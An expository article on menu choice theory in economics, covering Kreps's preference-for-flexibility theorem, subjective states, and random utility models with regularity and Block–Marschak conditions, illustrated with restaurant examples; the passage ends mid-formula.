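# Random preferences over menus: Kreps's framework, order-independent stochastic choice and random consideration

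## Choosing a menu and choosing from a menu

Menu choice theory is the part of microeconomics that studies two-step decisions. A person first picks a menu, which is a set of options, and later picks one option from it. The standard example is choosing a restaurant and then ordering a meal. A traveller who chooses between a fixed ticket and a changeable one also makes a two-step decision.

The American economist David Kreps gave the theory its modern form in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). The paper studied how people rank menus and showed when an observer can interpret a preference for larger menus as uncertainty about their own future tastes. Later economists added probabilities, such as how often a person orders steak when salad is also on the menu, and the possibility that people overlook some of the options.

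### Alternatives, menus and preferences

An alternative, or option, is a single thing that a person can finally choose, such as a steak. Let X be the finite set of all alternatives. A menu is any non-empty subset of X. Below, A and B stand for menus, and a and b stand for alternatives. The union A ∪ B is the menu that contains everything on A and everything on B.

A menu is a set of options, and a set has no order, so {steak, salad} and {salad, steak} are the same menu. An order-independent theory of choice from menus makes one prediction for each menu, regardless of the order in which its options are listed.

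People's choices sometimes depend on the order in which options are listed. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, describe several reasons: people look harder at the first few items, remember the last few more vividly, and notice a cheap item more when expensive ones surround it. Their model starts from lists, so a person's choices may or may not satisfy "order invariance". A model of menus builds this property into its notation, and violations can't be detected in data that record only which options were available.

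A preference over alternatives is a ranking, possibly with ties, that is complete (the person can compare any two alternatives) and transitive (if a is at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c). A utility function u represents the ranking by assigning each alternative a number, with u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when a is at least as good as b, so only the order of the numbers matters.

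A choice function gives, for each menu, the option or options that the person picks from it. Economists usually observe choices and not preferences, so they infer preferences from choices. If someone orders steak when salad was available, they infer that the person likes steak at least as much as salad. This inference assumes that people choose what they like best, which the observer can partly check. For example, no complete and transitive preference explains the choices of someone who orders steak from {steak, salad, soup} but only salad from {steak, salad}.

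### The standard model

A menu preference, written ≿, is a complete and transitive ranking of menus. A ≻ B means that A is strictly better than B, and A ~ B means that the two are equally good.

In the standard model a menu preference comes from a single preference over alternatives, which the person already knows. Menu A is at least as good as menu B if, for every option b in B, some option a in A is at least as good as b. In terms of utility, the value of a menu is the value of its best option:

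V(A) = max u(a), taken over all a in A.

The person chooses a maximal menu, meaning that no other available menu is better, and later picks the best option on it. If steak has utility 3, salad 2 and soup 1, the menus {steak} and {steak, salad, soup} are both worth 3, because the diner will order steak from either one.

That is a strong assumption, and many reasonable people would rank menus differently. Suppose steak is better than salad. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, describe six ways to rank the three possible menus and give at least one sensible explanation for each.

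| Ranking | A situation that produces it |
| --- | --- |
| {steak} ~ {steak, salad} ≻ {salad} | The person will choose, and cares only about the meal (the standard model) |
| {steak} ≻ {steak, salad} ≻ {salad} | A random device will choose, and the person maximises expected utility |
| {steak} ≻ {steak, salad} ~ {salad} | A random device will choose, and the person looks only at the worst case |
| {steak, salad} ≻ {steak} ≻ {salad} | The person values freedom of choice, or might want salad when the time comes |
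| {steak} ≻ {salad} ≻ {steak, salad} | The person receives everything on the menu and dislikes both dishes |
| {steak, salad} ≻ {steak} ~ {salad} | The person cares about freedom of choice and nothing else |

The ranking in the top row could also come from a very optimistic person who leaves the decision to chance and looks only at the best possible outcome. So a menu preference that fits the standard model does not prove that the person expects to choose from the menu.

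### Kreps's one-axiom test

How could an observer tell, from a ranking of menus alone, whether the standard model produced it? Kreps gave the answer as a benchmark and left the proof to the reader. Suppose X is finite and the observer knows the person's complete and transitive ranking of all menus. Then the ranking comes from one complete and transitive preference over alternatives if and only if

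A ≿ B implies A ~ A ∪ B.

If restaurant A is at least as good as restaurant B, then a restaurant that serves everything on both menus is exactly as good as A.

For one direction, suppose the standard model holds and A ≿ B. Then for every option in B, some option in A is at least as good. The same is trivially true for every option in A, so A ≿ A ∪ B. Since A ∪ B contains every option in A, we also have A ∪ B ≿ A. So A and A ∪ B are equally good.

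For the other direction, suppose that the axiom holds. We first use menus with one option to define a preference over alternatives: a is at least as good as b when {a} ≿ {b}. This ranking is complete and transitive because ≿ is.

Next, let A be any menu, with its options numbered from best to worst, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. We show that A ~ {a₁} by building the menu up one option at a time. Suppose that the menu of the first k options is as good as {a₁}, which is trivially true for k = 1. Since {a₁} ≿ {aₖ₊₁}, transitivity makes this menu at least as good as {aₖ₊₁}. By the axiom, adding aₖ₊₁ then leaves the menu as good as before, so the menu of the first k + 1 options is also as good as {a₁}. After n − 1 steps, we have A ~ {a₁}.

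So every menu is exactly as good as its best option alone. If a₁ is the best option in A and b₁ the best in B, then A ≿ B holds exactly when a₁ is at least as good as b₁, or equivalently, when for every option in B, A contains one at least as good. This is how the standard model ranks menus. The preference over alternatives is unique because the ranking of one-option menus determines it.

The proof requires menus to be finite. Suppose the alternatives are the whole numbers, and a person is indifferent among all finite menus, indifferent among all infinite menus, and strictly prefers any infinite menu to any finite one. Kreps's axiom holds here, since adding a finite menu to an infinite one leaves it infinite and the union of two finite menus is finite. But all finite menus tie, so under the standard model every menu would have to tie.

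Lahiri (2018), in *Indirect Utility Reflecting Anxiety and Flexibility of Choice*, uses two conditions that are together equivalent to Kreps's axiom. The subset condition says that a menu is at least as good as each of its subsets, and the union condition says that A ≿ B implies A ≿ A ∪ B. Either can fail without the other. For example, two people might follow the standard model except when the best dishes on two menus are equally good. One finds it stressful to pick between equally good dishes and so prefers the menu with fewer of them, which violates the subset condition. The other prefers the menu with more of them, which violates the union condition. Kreps's theorem on preference for flexibility keeps the subset condition and drops the union condition, so a union can be strictly better than each of the menus it combines.

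### Revealed preference for menus

In the abstract of his 1979 paper, Kreps calls the standard case "revealed preference". The ordinary theory of choice relies mainly on two consistency conditions. First, an option that a person picks from a menu must also be a pick from any subset of that menu that contains it. Second, an option that is a pick from each of several menus must be a pick from their union. In *Rationalizability of menu preferences* (2017), Tyson matches each of these with a condition on menu rankings. The first corresponds to the condition that a menu is at least as good as each of its subsets. The second corresponds to the condition that a menu at least as good as each of several others is at least as good as their union.

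The standard model also lets an observer predict a person's meal from their preferences over restaurants. If steak is on menu A and the person is indifferent between A and a restaurant that serves only steak, then steak is one of their best options in A. The observer can therefore predict that they will order steak from A, or something they like equally well. If they order a dish they like less, the model is wrong about them.

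All this assumes a very large amount of data, since ten dishes make 1,023 menus and more than half a million pairs to compare. Tyson replaces Kreps's axiom with one that works for whatever menus the observer has. If A is strictly better than each menu in some collection, and every option on another menu D appears on at least one of those menus, then A must be strictly better than D.

An example with three restaurants shows why this is useful. Suppose a diner strictly prefers {steak, soup} to both {steak, salad} and {soup, salad}. Kreps's axiom does not restrict these data, because they do not include the union of any two of the menus. But the standard model cannot hold, since one of the other two restaurants also serves the best dish on {steak, soup} and so should be at least as good. Tyson's axiom rules the pattern out. The two worse menus together contain everything on {steak, soup}, so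 {steak, soup} would have to be strictly better than itself.

The same reasoning works for budgets. Suppose a consumer owns one unit each of two goods and can trade them at market prices. Anything this consumer can afford at prices of 1 and 2 is also affordable either at prices of 1 and 1 or at prices of 1 and 4. So a consumer who would rather face prices of 2 and 1 than either of those must also prefer 2 and 1 to 1 and 2. But sparse data can leave the underlying preference open. For one ranking of these four budgets, Tyson gives two utility functions that both generate it but rank two particular bundles in opposite orders.

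### Random choice

So far the person always makes the same choice from the same menu. Real data seldom look like that. A random choice rule allows for variation by giving, for each menu A and each option a in A, the probability ρ(a, A) that the person chooses a from A. These probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1 for each menu. For example, a rule might have ρ(steak, {steak, salad}) = 0.7 and ρ(salad, {steak, salad}) = 0.3. A person who always picks the same single option from each menu is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

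Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, distinguish two ways to read such numbers. The probabilities can describe a population of people, each with a stable preference, in which case 0.7 is the share who choose steak. They can also describe one person whose choices vary, in which case 0.7 is how often that person chooses steak. Population data don't show which choices the same person made. In Chambers and Echenique's example, an economist knows how many people bought Italian wine in one shop and how many bought French cheese in another, but not whether the people who bought French in one shop were the ones who bought Italian in the other.

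Which reading is right matters for menus. If 70 diners in 100 always want steak and 30 always want salad, every one of them can satisfy Kreps's axiom. The steak eaters lose nothing when the kitchen stops making salad. If instead each diner wants steak on 70 per cent of evenings, without knowing in advance which ones, each has a reason to prefer a restaurant that serves both. Sales from {steak, salad} are the same in the two cases, so random choices from menus do not on their own show that anyone would prefer a larger menu.

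### Two kinds of data

An observer can record choices among menus, choices from menus, or both. Choices among menus show what a person expects to want, and choices from menus show what the person turns out to want. Ahn and Sarver's *Preference for flexibility and random choice* (2013) combines a ranking of menus in one period with random choices from menus in the next. Each kind of data implies its own set of possible future tastes, and the main result characterises when the two sets agree, so that the person correctly anticipates their later choices. Choices among menus can also be random, in which case the data are the probabilities of picking each menu from a collection of menus.

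Choices between menus and choices from menus can favour different menus. Lahiri retells an experiment in which a shop let customers taste jams and offered them a dollar off a jar. More people came over when the table had 24 varieties than when it had six, but only 3 per cent bought a jar, against 30 per cent with six. Walking up to the table is something like choosing a menu, and buying a jar is choosing from it. The comparison is loose because the shoppers did not see the two tables side by side, and only some later studies of such "choice overload" have reproduced the effect.

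A random choice rule needs separate choice frequencies for each menu. Azrieli and Rehbeck (2025), in *Marginal stochastic choice*, point out that these are often hard to observe outside the laboratory. An analyst may know how often each menu was available and how often people chose each option overall, but not which choices came from which menu. Azrieli and Rehbeck show that the random utility model, which explains choice probabilities by drawing a preference at random, has no testable implications for such data.

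## Kreps's theorem on preference for flexibility

The standard model can't represent a diner who prefers a restaurant that serves both steak and chicken because they don't yet know which they will want. Kreps found two conditions that determine which rankings of menus could come from such a person.

Condition 1.3, preference for flexibility, is the subset condition again. Condition 1.5 is ordinal submodularity:

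if A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

If adding chicken to a menu is worthless to the diner, adding it is still worthless once the menu also has fish.

Kreps's Theorem 1 concerns a finite set X of alternatives and a complete and transitive ranking of the menus. The ranking satisfies both conditions if and only if there are a finite set S and a function U such that the ranking orders menus by

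V(A) = Σₛ max U(a, s),

where the maximum runs over the options a in A and the sum runs over the members s of S.

Each member of S is a subjective state, a possible future taste, and U(a, s) is the utility of option a to a person with taste s. The formula can be read as describing a person who picks a menu, learns their taste, and then picks the best available option for that taste. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, point out that the sum can also be treated as an expected value in which all the states are equally likely. With only one state, the formula reduces to the standard model.

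### What each condition rules out

One half of the theorem is quick to check. Adding options to a menu can't lower a maximum, so any ranking that comes from the formula satisfies condition 1.3. For condition 1.5, suppose A ~ A ∪ B. In each state the best option in A ∪ B is at least as good as the best option in A. The two sums are equal, so the maxima are equal in every state. The person therefore never strictly prefers something in B to everything in A. This remains true after adding C to both menus, so A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C.

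Condition 1.3 is not enough on its own. Take three dishes a, b and c, and suppose that the full menu {a, b, c} is strictly better than every other menu and that all the others tie. Larger menus are never worse in this ranking. But {a} ~ {a, b}, so under the formula b is not strictly better than a in any state, and adding b to {a, c} would add no value. This contradicts {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}.

The ranking makes sense for a very cautious diner who might turn out to crave any one of the three dishes and who judges a restaurant by the worst evening they could have there. Any restaurant that lacks one of the dishes scores 0, and the restaurant with all three scores 1. This diner is uncertain about future tastes in an ordinary sense, but condition 1.5 excludes them. Dekel and colleagues call this worst-case model potentially interesting and note that Kreps's requirements leave it out. So among people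 who are unsure what they will want, the theorem covers only those for whom an improvement in any one state always makes the menu better.

Condition 1.5 does not imply condition 1.3 either. Someone who always prefers the shorter menu violates 1.3 but satisfies 1.5, since for them A ~ A ∪ B only when A already contains B.

### The proof

The other half of the theorem starts from a ranking that satisfies the two conditions and builds the states. Say that A dominates B if A ~ A ∪ B, so that adding B's options to A is worthless. Every menu dominates its own subsets. Domination has two more properties:

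- If A dominates both B and C, then A dominates B ∪ C. Since A ~ A ∪ B, condition 1.5 gives A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C. But A ~ A ∪ C, so A ~ A ∪ B ∪ C.
- If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. Since B ~ B ∪ C, condition 1.5 gives A ∪ B ~ A ∪ B ∪ C, and so A ~ A ∪ B ∪ C. The menu A ∪ C lies between A and A ∪ B ∪ C, so by condition 1.3 it ties with both.

Let f(A) be the union of all the menus that A dominates. By the first property, A dominates f(A), so f(A) is the largest menu that A dominates. Because f(A) also contains A, we have A ~ f(A). For example, if the diner never wants chicken when steak is available, f({steak}) contains chicken.

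A menu K is closed if f(K) = K. Adding any new option to a closed menu makes it strictly better. Each f(A) is closed, because A dominates f(A) and f(A) dominates f(f(A)), so the second property puts f(f(A)) inside f(A). The rest of the proof depends on the fact that a closed menu K that contains A also contains all of f(A). This holds because K dominates A and A dominates f(A), so K dominates f(A), which therefore lies in f(K) = K.

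The proof uses the closed menus as the states. For each closed menu K, choose a negative number w(K), and let

U(a, K) = w(K) if a is in K, and 0 if it is not.

In state K the person prefers every option outside K to every option inside K, and is otherwise indifferent. The best option in A is therefore worth w(K) if A lies inside K, and 0 otherwise. So V(A) is the sum of w(K) over all closed menus K that contain A. A closed menu contains A exactly when it contains f(A), so V(A) = V(f(A)). Since A ~ f(A) as well, it is enough for V to rank the closed menus correctly.

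The proof chooses weights that do that, starting with the best indifference class and working down. The best class contains the full menu X, which is its only closed menu because any menu as good as X dominates X. X gets the weight −1.

Take the next class down, and let K be a closed menu in it. Any larger closed menu L that contains K is strictly better than K, since otherwise K would dominate L and f(K) would be larger than K. So L belongs to a higher class and already has its weight. Let the subtotal of K be the sum of the weights of all such L. Then pick one number for the whole class, lower than the number of the class above and lower than every subtotal in the class. Set w(K) to this number minus the subtotal of K, so that w(K) is negative. Every closed menu in the class now has the same V, which is lower than the V of every better class. There are finitely many classes, so the procedure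 ends.

### Steak and chicken

Kreps illustrates the idea with a diner who expects to want steak with probability .9 and chicken with probability .1. Getting the dish they want is worth 1 and getting the other is worth 0. The menu {steak} is then worth .9, {chicken} is worth .1, and {steak, chicken} is worth 1.

An observer of menu choices sees only the ranking {steak, chicken} ≻ {steak} ≻ {chicken}. In the proof for this ranking, all three menus are closed, since adding the missing dish to a one-dish menu always improves it. The full menu gets the weight −1. The menus {steak} and {chicken} each have the subtotal −1, so if their classes get the numbers −2 and −3, their weights are −1 and −2 respectively.

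| Menu | Best utility in state {steak} | Best utility in state {chicken} | Best utility in state {steak, chicken} | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {steak} | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| {chicken} | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| {steak, chicken} | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The ranking is right, but the states are very different from those in the story. The state {steak} is named after a closed menu, and in it the diner wants chicken, the only dish outside that menu. In state {chicken} they want steak, and getting it matters twice as much. In the third state they don't care which dish they get. A diner with .9 and .1 in mind would make the same choice between any two restaurants as a diner with these three states in mind.

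### Why the probabilities have no content

The .9 and .1 can't be recovered even if the observer somehow knows that there are two states, one for each dish. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, gives the algebra. Write Kreps's formula with explicit beliefs, where μ(s) is the probability of taste s:

V(A) = Σₛ μ(s) max uₛ(a).

We can replace the probabilities μ(s) with any others μ′(s) that are positive wherever μ(s) is, and replace each utility uₛ(a) with uₛ(a) μ(s)/μ′(s). Every product of a probability and a utility stays the same, so V does too.

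For example, suppose a second diner expects to want steak only one evening in ten, but steak is then worth 9 to them. On the other nine evenings they want chicken, which is then worth 1/9. The menus are again worth .9, .1 and 1, so this diner makes the same menu choices as the first, who wants steak on nearly every evening.

Probabilities have more content in the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage (1954), which derives a person's beliefs from their bets. If someone would rather win a prize when it rains than win the same prize when it doesn't, they think rain is more likely than not, provided that the prize is worth the same to them in both cases. Kreps's model has no prize of constant value to bet with, because its states are themselves tastes and a dish is worth different amounts in different states.

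### Different tastes behind the same ranking

The tastes themselves are not pinned down either. Suppose a diner ranks menus made from steak, chicken and fish by length, so that any three-dish menu is better than any two-dish menu and any two-dish menu is better than any one-dish menu. Dekel and colleagues give two sets of states for this ranking (with letters where the table has dishes):

| Dish | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 |
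| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With states 1 to 3, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. With states 4 to 6, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both sets give the right ranking, as do all six states together. The two sets have no taste in common, because the diner has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two dishes in each of states 1 to 3, but is never indifferent between dishes in states 4 to 6.

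An observer therefore cannot measure how uncertain a person is about the future by counting their possible tastes. States 1 to 3 are a strict subset of states 1 to 6, yet the two sets are consistent with exactly the same behaviour. Dekel and colleagues avoid this problem by letting menus contain lotteries over dishes and requiring each future taste to follow expected utility, which makes the set of tastes essentially unique.

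### The ordinal version

Theorem 1′ replaces the sum by any strictly increasing function of the best utilities in the various states. If the utilities are positive, for example, the function could be their product or the sum of their squares. Theorem 1′ allows exactly the same rankings as Theorem 1. It allows every ranking that Theorem 1 allows because a sum is a strictly increasing function. Conversely, the argument that a sum satisfies conditions 1.3 and 1.5 works for any strictly increasing function, so by Theorem 1 every ranking that Theorem 1′ allows can also be represented by a sum.

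So we can't tell from a ranking of menus whether a person really adds up utilities across states. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, which uses states 1 to 3 from the table, a menu's value is the best utility in state 1 times the best utility in state 2, plus the best utility in state 3. Every one-dish menu is worth 3, the menus {steak, fish} and {chicken, fish} are worth 4, {steak, chicken} is worth 5, and the full menu is worth 6. No sum with the same three tastes gives this ranking. Since the one-dish menus tie, having the favourite dish would have to add the same amount in each state, and then all the two-dish menus would tie as well.

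But a sum does work with different tastes. Let the utilities of steak, chicken and fish be 3, 0 and 1 in the first state, 0, 3 and 1 in the second, and 4, 4 and 5 in the third. Each one-dish menu is worth 7, {steak, fish} and {chicken, fish} are worth 9, {steak, chicken} is worth 10, and the full menu is worth 11. The same preference over menus therefore fits a sum with one set of tastes and a product with another.

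### Which sets of tastes will do

Kreps's Theorem 2 describes how the set of states can change while the ranking of menus stays the same. Dekel and colleagues comment that there seems to be no simple or useful statement of these changes. But the ordinal version with finitely many options has a usable test. A set of tastes is admissible if and only if, for all menus A and B, A dominates B exactly when there is no state in which the person strictly prefers something in B to everything in A.

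The test is necessary because a strictly increasing function rises whenever the best utility rises in any state. To see that it is sufficient, suppose the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B in every state, and strictly better in some state. By the test A dominates B, so A ≿ B. If the two menus tied, B would also dominate A, which is impossible because A is strictly better in some state. So A ≻ B. The ranking is therefore strictly increasing in the best utilities, and some strictly increasing function represents it.

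For the diner who ranks menus by length, a set of states passes the test exactly when each dish is the strict favourite in at least one state. Both sets in the table pass. For steak and chicken, there must be one state in which the diner prefers steak and one in which they prefer chicken, and the observer can add any others, including one in which the diner is indifferent.

If a person is indifferent between {steak} and {steak, chicken}, then in every admissible set of tastes they like steak at least as much as chicken in every state. If they strictly prefer the larger menu, then every admissible set has a state in which they would rather have chicken. The observer therefore learns which options the person might want when certain others are available, but not how often or how strongly.

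### How many states are needed

The states in Kreps's proof are the closed menus, and there can be many of them. With ten dishes, a person who ranks menus by length has 1,023. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, calculated the smallest number of states that the ordinal version needs. It is the size of the largest collection of closed menus in which no menu contains another and none is the intersection of other closed menus.

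In any single state, the sets of the form "everything no better than this dish" are nested, since a better dish has a larger set below it. In an admissible set of tastes, all these sets are closed menus, and each closed menu that isn't an intersection of others must be one of them in some state. Two such menus that aren't nested must come from different states, so the number of states is at least the size of the largest collection of these menus in which no two are nested. A theorem of Robert Dilworth shows that this many states is also enough.

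One of their examples can be illustrated with curries. Suppose a diner will want either the hottest curry or the mildest one, and medium is always their second choice. The closed menus are {mild}, {medium}, {hot}, {mild, medium}, {medium, hot} and the full menu. The menu {mild, hot} isn't closed, because adding medium does not improve it. Kreps's proof would use six states. But {medium} is the intersection of {mild, medium} and {medium, hot}, so it can be crossed out. Among the five menus that remain, no three are mutually non-nested, and two states are enough, one in which hotter is better and one in which milder is better. If {medium} is not crossed out, the menus {mild}, {medium} and {hot} seem to show that three states are necessary.

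For the person who ranks menus drawn from ten dishes by length, the minimum number of states is ten. Every smaller closed menu is an intersection of nine-dish menus, and none of the ten nine-dish menus contains another. The ranking determines this minimum, even though it doesn't determine the states themselves. The person may have more tastes in mind than the minimum.

### Dropping the two conditions

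Gorno (2016) proved in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* that any complete and transitive ranking of the menus from a finite set has an additive form if some states can count against a menu. The value of a menu is then the sum of its best utilities in some states minus the sum of its best utilities in the others. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique bound the number of states for this form too, showing that 2 × (2ⁿ − 1) are always enough with n options.

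Suppose a dieter has the ranking {salad} ≻ {salad, cake} ≻ {cake}, which violates condition 1.3. Let salad be worth 3 and cake 2 in a positive state, and salad 0 and cake 1 in a negative state. Then {salad} is worth 3 − 0 = 3, {salad, cake} is worth 3 − 1 = 2, and {cake} is worth 2 − 1 = 1. The negative state is a craving that the dieter would rather not be able to satisfy. The cautious diner's preference, which violates condition 1.5, also has such a form, with one positive state for each dish and one negative state for each pair of dishes.

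A sum over states whose terms can be positive or negative fits any ranking of menus, so it has no testable content. Kreps's two conditions, 1.3 and 1.5, together allow every sign to be positive.

When negative states are possible, even the sign of a state is ambiguous, as Dekel and colleagues show in an example with three options and five states.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
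| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One formula gives states 1 to 4 the weights 2, 5, −3 and 1. Another uses only states 1, 2 and 5, with the weights −1, 6 and 3. Both produce the ranking {a, b} ≻ {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c} ≻ {a} ≻ {b} ≻ {b, c} ≻ {c}. State 1 has a positive weight in the first formula and a negative weight in the second. Dekel and colleagues note that other additive formulas with the same states have the same signs. So an observer who sees that this person sometimes wants to restrict themselves can't tell whether the person welcomes or dreads the taste in state 1.

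### Infinitely many options

The theorem needs a finite set of options, and with infinitely many, two different things can go wrong.

One is that the map f stops working. The person who cares only whether a menu of whole numbers is finite or infinite, and prefers the infinite ones, is again an example. This ranking satisfies conditions 1.3 and 1.5. But {1} and {2} both tie with {1, 2}, so in every state the person must be indifferent between 1 and 2, and likewise between any other two numbers. Then no menu could be better than another. The map fails because {1} dominates every finite menu but not their union, the set of all whole numbers. If A dominates B and C, it also dominates B ∪ C, and the same holds for any finite number of menus, but not always for infinitely many.

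The other problem is that there may not be enough real numbers to represent the ranking. Suppose each option is a pair (x, y) of numbers between 0 and 1, and the person has one known taste. They prefer the option with the higher x and, if the x values are equal, the one with the higher y. They rank finite menus by the best option. Both conditions hold, but no function V represents the ranking. For each x, the values of {(x, 0)} and {(x, 1)} would be the ends of an interval, and the intervals for different x could not overlap. Each interval would then contain a rational number that is in none of the others, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of x but only countably many rational numbers.

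Continuity rules out such cases. Suppose that the options form a compact metric space, such as a closed interval, and that similar menus have similar places in the ranking. Two menus are similar if each option on either menu is close to some option on the other. Kreps showed that continuous utilities lead to a continuous ranking and thought that the converse was reasonable, but could not prove it, because the proof gave only lower semi-continuous utilities. A lower semi-continuous function may have no maximum. For example, let each option z between 0 and 1 have utility z, except that z = 1 has utility 0. The utilities get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so a person in that state has no best option to choose, although the interpretation of the formula requires one.

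Evren (2020) supplied the missing proof in *Preference for Flexibility*, with continuous utilities and a continuous function that combines them. The chapter, first drafted in 2007, also covers people who cannot compare every pair of menus.

### Whether the states are in the person's mind

One objection to the theorem is that the states may have nothing to do with what the person is thinking. Someone can rank menus by length because they like having a choice, or because a long menu feels generous, while knowing that they will order fish. The theorem still assigns this person three or more possible tastes.

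Kreps replies that the approach is descriptive. The theorem shows that the person chooses among menus as if they were "uncertain about future tastes", whatever they actually think. This is a good answer for predicting choices among menus. Every admissible set of states gives the same ranking when combined with the right function of the utilities, whether or not any of the states is real.

This answer is weaker for other uses. Suppose we treat the states as equally likely and use them to predict what the diner who ranks menus by length will order from {steak, chicken}. With states 1 to 3 of the earlier table, the diner prefers steak in one state, prefers chicken in another and is indifferent in the third, so each dish has a probability of one half if ties break evenly. With states 4 to 6, the diner orders chicken with probability two thirds. Neither prediction fits a person who likes long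 menus and always eats fish. So the descriptive reading works only if nobody uses the states to forecast the second choice.

Kreps later proposed using the theorem to model unforeseen contingencies, which are possibilities that a person does not think of when deciding, as opposed to ones they consider and dismiss. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, describe the proposal and why economists wanted such a model. Much of the appeal of a short contract over a long one is that the near future is easier to foresee. If people gave unforeseen events a probability of zero, they would see no harm in ignoring those events, and a short contract would not have this advantage. Kreps suggested that the observer look instead at how much flexibility people want to keep. People who know they can't list everything that might happen won't want to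 commit to an exact action, even for each event they can list.

In this version, a contract assigns a menu to each event the person can foresee, and the person later picks an action from the menu for the event that occurs. The formula adds up the best utility in each subjective state within each foreseen event. The subjective states represent whatever the person did not foresee.

Dekel and colleagues themselves raise a puzzle about this. The formula describes someone who has a complete list of how they might feel about each action. If the person really has that list, it is doubtful that anything important is unforeseen. If they don't, the list is the economist's device, and Kreps's descriptive reading is the only one available. Dekel and colleagues do not choose between the two. Their 1998 survey also raises the practical objection that the model has no meaningful subjective probabilities,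 because the preferences depend on the state. Economists would need such probabilities to use the model to study contracts between people who have to share beliefs about the future.

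## Choice probabilities from random preferences

Two diners can rank all menus the same way even if one wants steak on nine evenings in ten and the other on one in ten, but they will order steak from {steak, chicken} at different rates. Choice frequencies therefore contain the probabilities that a ranking of menus does not determine. The random utility model is the standard way to infer tastes from those frequencies.

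A strict ordering ranks all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties. Three alternatives have six strict orderings, and n alternatives have n! of them. The model assumes a probability distribution μ over these orderings. Each time a person faces a menu, one ordering comes up at random according to μ, and the person chooses the option on the menu that ranks highest in it. So

ρ(a, A) = the total probability, under μ, of the orderings in which a is the best option in A.

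The distribution μ must be the same for every menu. If it could change from menu to menu, the model would fit any choices.

Im (2024), in slides on Tomasz Strzalecki's textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025), gives an example with three alternatives. With dishes in place of letters, the ordering steak > chicken > fish has probability .5 and each of the other five has probability .1. Chicken beats fish in the ordering with probability .5 and in two of the others, so a diner who faces {chicken, fish} orders chicken with probability .7. The full set of choice probabilities is:

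| Menu | Steak | Chicken | Fish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {steak, chicken} | .7 | .3 | |
| {steak, fish} | .7 | | .3 |
| {chicken, fish} | | .7 | .3 |
| {steak, chicken, fish} | .6 | .2 | .2 |

The name "random utility" comes from an equivalent version in which a utility function is drawn at random. Saito (2019), in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*, shows that the two versions produce the same choice probabilities, because a choice depends only on the order of the utilities. How much better steak is than chicken therefore doesn't affect the choice probabilities, but it does affect the value of a menu in Kreps's formula.

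### Why ties need a rule

If μ could put weight on rankings with ties, the model would have no content, because someone who is indifferent among all dishes could choose according to any random choice rule. They might order steak 90 per cent of the time from {steak, chicken} and 5 per cent of the time when fish is available too.

Economists who record one choice per menu can therefore either assume that ties have probability zero or add a tie-breaking rule, as Lin (2020) points out in *Random Non-Expected Utility*. A rule that works the same way in every menu, such as alphabetical order, turns each ranking with ties into a strict ordering and so leads back to the original model. Problems arise only when tie-breaking can vary with the menu.

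Saito defines ρ(a, A) as the probability that a is at least as good as everything else in A. In a menu of two options, a tie counts toward both options' probabilities, so they add up to 1 plus the probability of a tie. Since choice probabilities must add up to 1, the definition implies that ties have probability zero.

The subjective states in Kreps's proof are full of ties, so without such a rule they do not predict what the person will order.

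### Regularity

If steak is the best dish on a long menu, it is also the best dish on any shorter menu that includes it. The orderings that lead to steak on the long menu are therefore a subset of those that lead to steak on the short one. This gives regularity: if a is in A and A is a subset of B, then

ρ(a, B) ≤ ρ(a, A).

With three alternatives, regularity is also sufficient if the observer has choice probabilities for every menu, because we can then compute μ directly. Chicken is the best dish in {chicken, fish} but not the best of all three exactly when the ordering is steak > chicken > fish. So the probability of this ordering is ρ(chicken, {chicken, fish}) − ρ(chicken, {steak, chicken, fish}), which in the table is .7 − .2 = .5. We can compute the probabilities of the other five orderings the same way. The six differences always add up to 1, and regularity ensures that none is negative.

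In another of Im's data sets, a diner orders chicken with probability .7 when steak is the only other dish, .7 when fish is the only other dish, and .8 when the menu has all three. The same calculation gives steak > chicken > fish a probability of .7 − .8 = −.1, so no μ can produce these choices.

Experiments have found such patterns. Im cites a 1982 study by Huber, Payne and Puto, who added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of two options but not the other. The share of the option that dominated the decoy rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points. Simonson (1989) found that an option's share rose by an average of 17.5 points when a new option made it a compromise between two extremes. Both studies used hypothetical choices. The jam experiment also appears to violate regularity, since a larger share of tasters bought nothing when there were more jams. But the larger table may have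 drawn people who were less interested in buying jam, and regularity applies only if μ is the same at both tables.

### The Block–Marschak inequalities

With four or more alternatives, regularity no longer guarantees that random preferences can explain the choice probabilities. Suppose diners order steak from {steak, chicken} with probability .5. Adding fish lowers this to .4, adding soup instead lowers it to .4, and adding both lowers it to .2. We can fill in the other probabilities so that regularity holds everywhere, but random preferences can't explain these numbers. Anyone who gives up steak when both dishes are added must prefer fish to steak or soup to steak. Only 10 per cent of diners switch when fish is added alone and 10 per cent when soup is, so at most 20 per cent can switch when both are added, but 30 per cent do.

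Block and Marschak (1960) found the general form of this argument. For each menu A and each option a in A, let

K(a, A) = Σ (−1)^(|E| − |A|) ρ(a, E),

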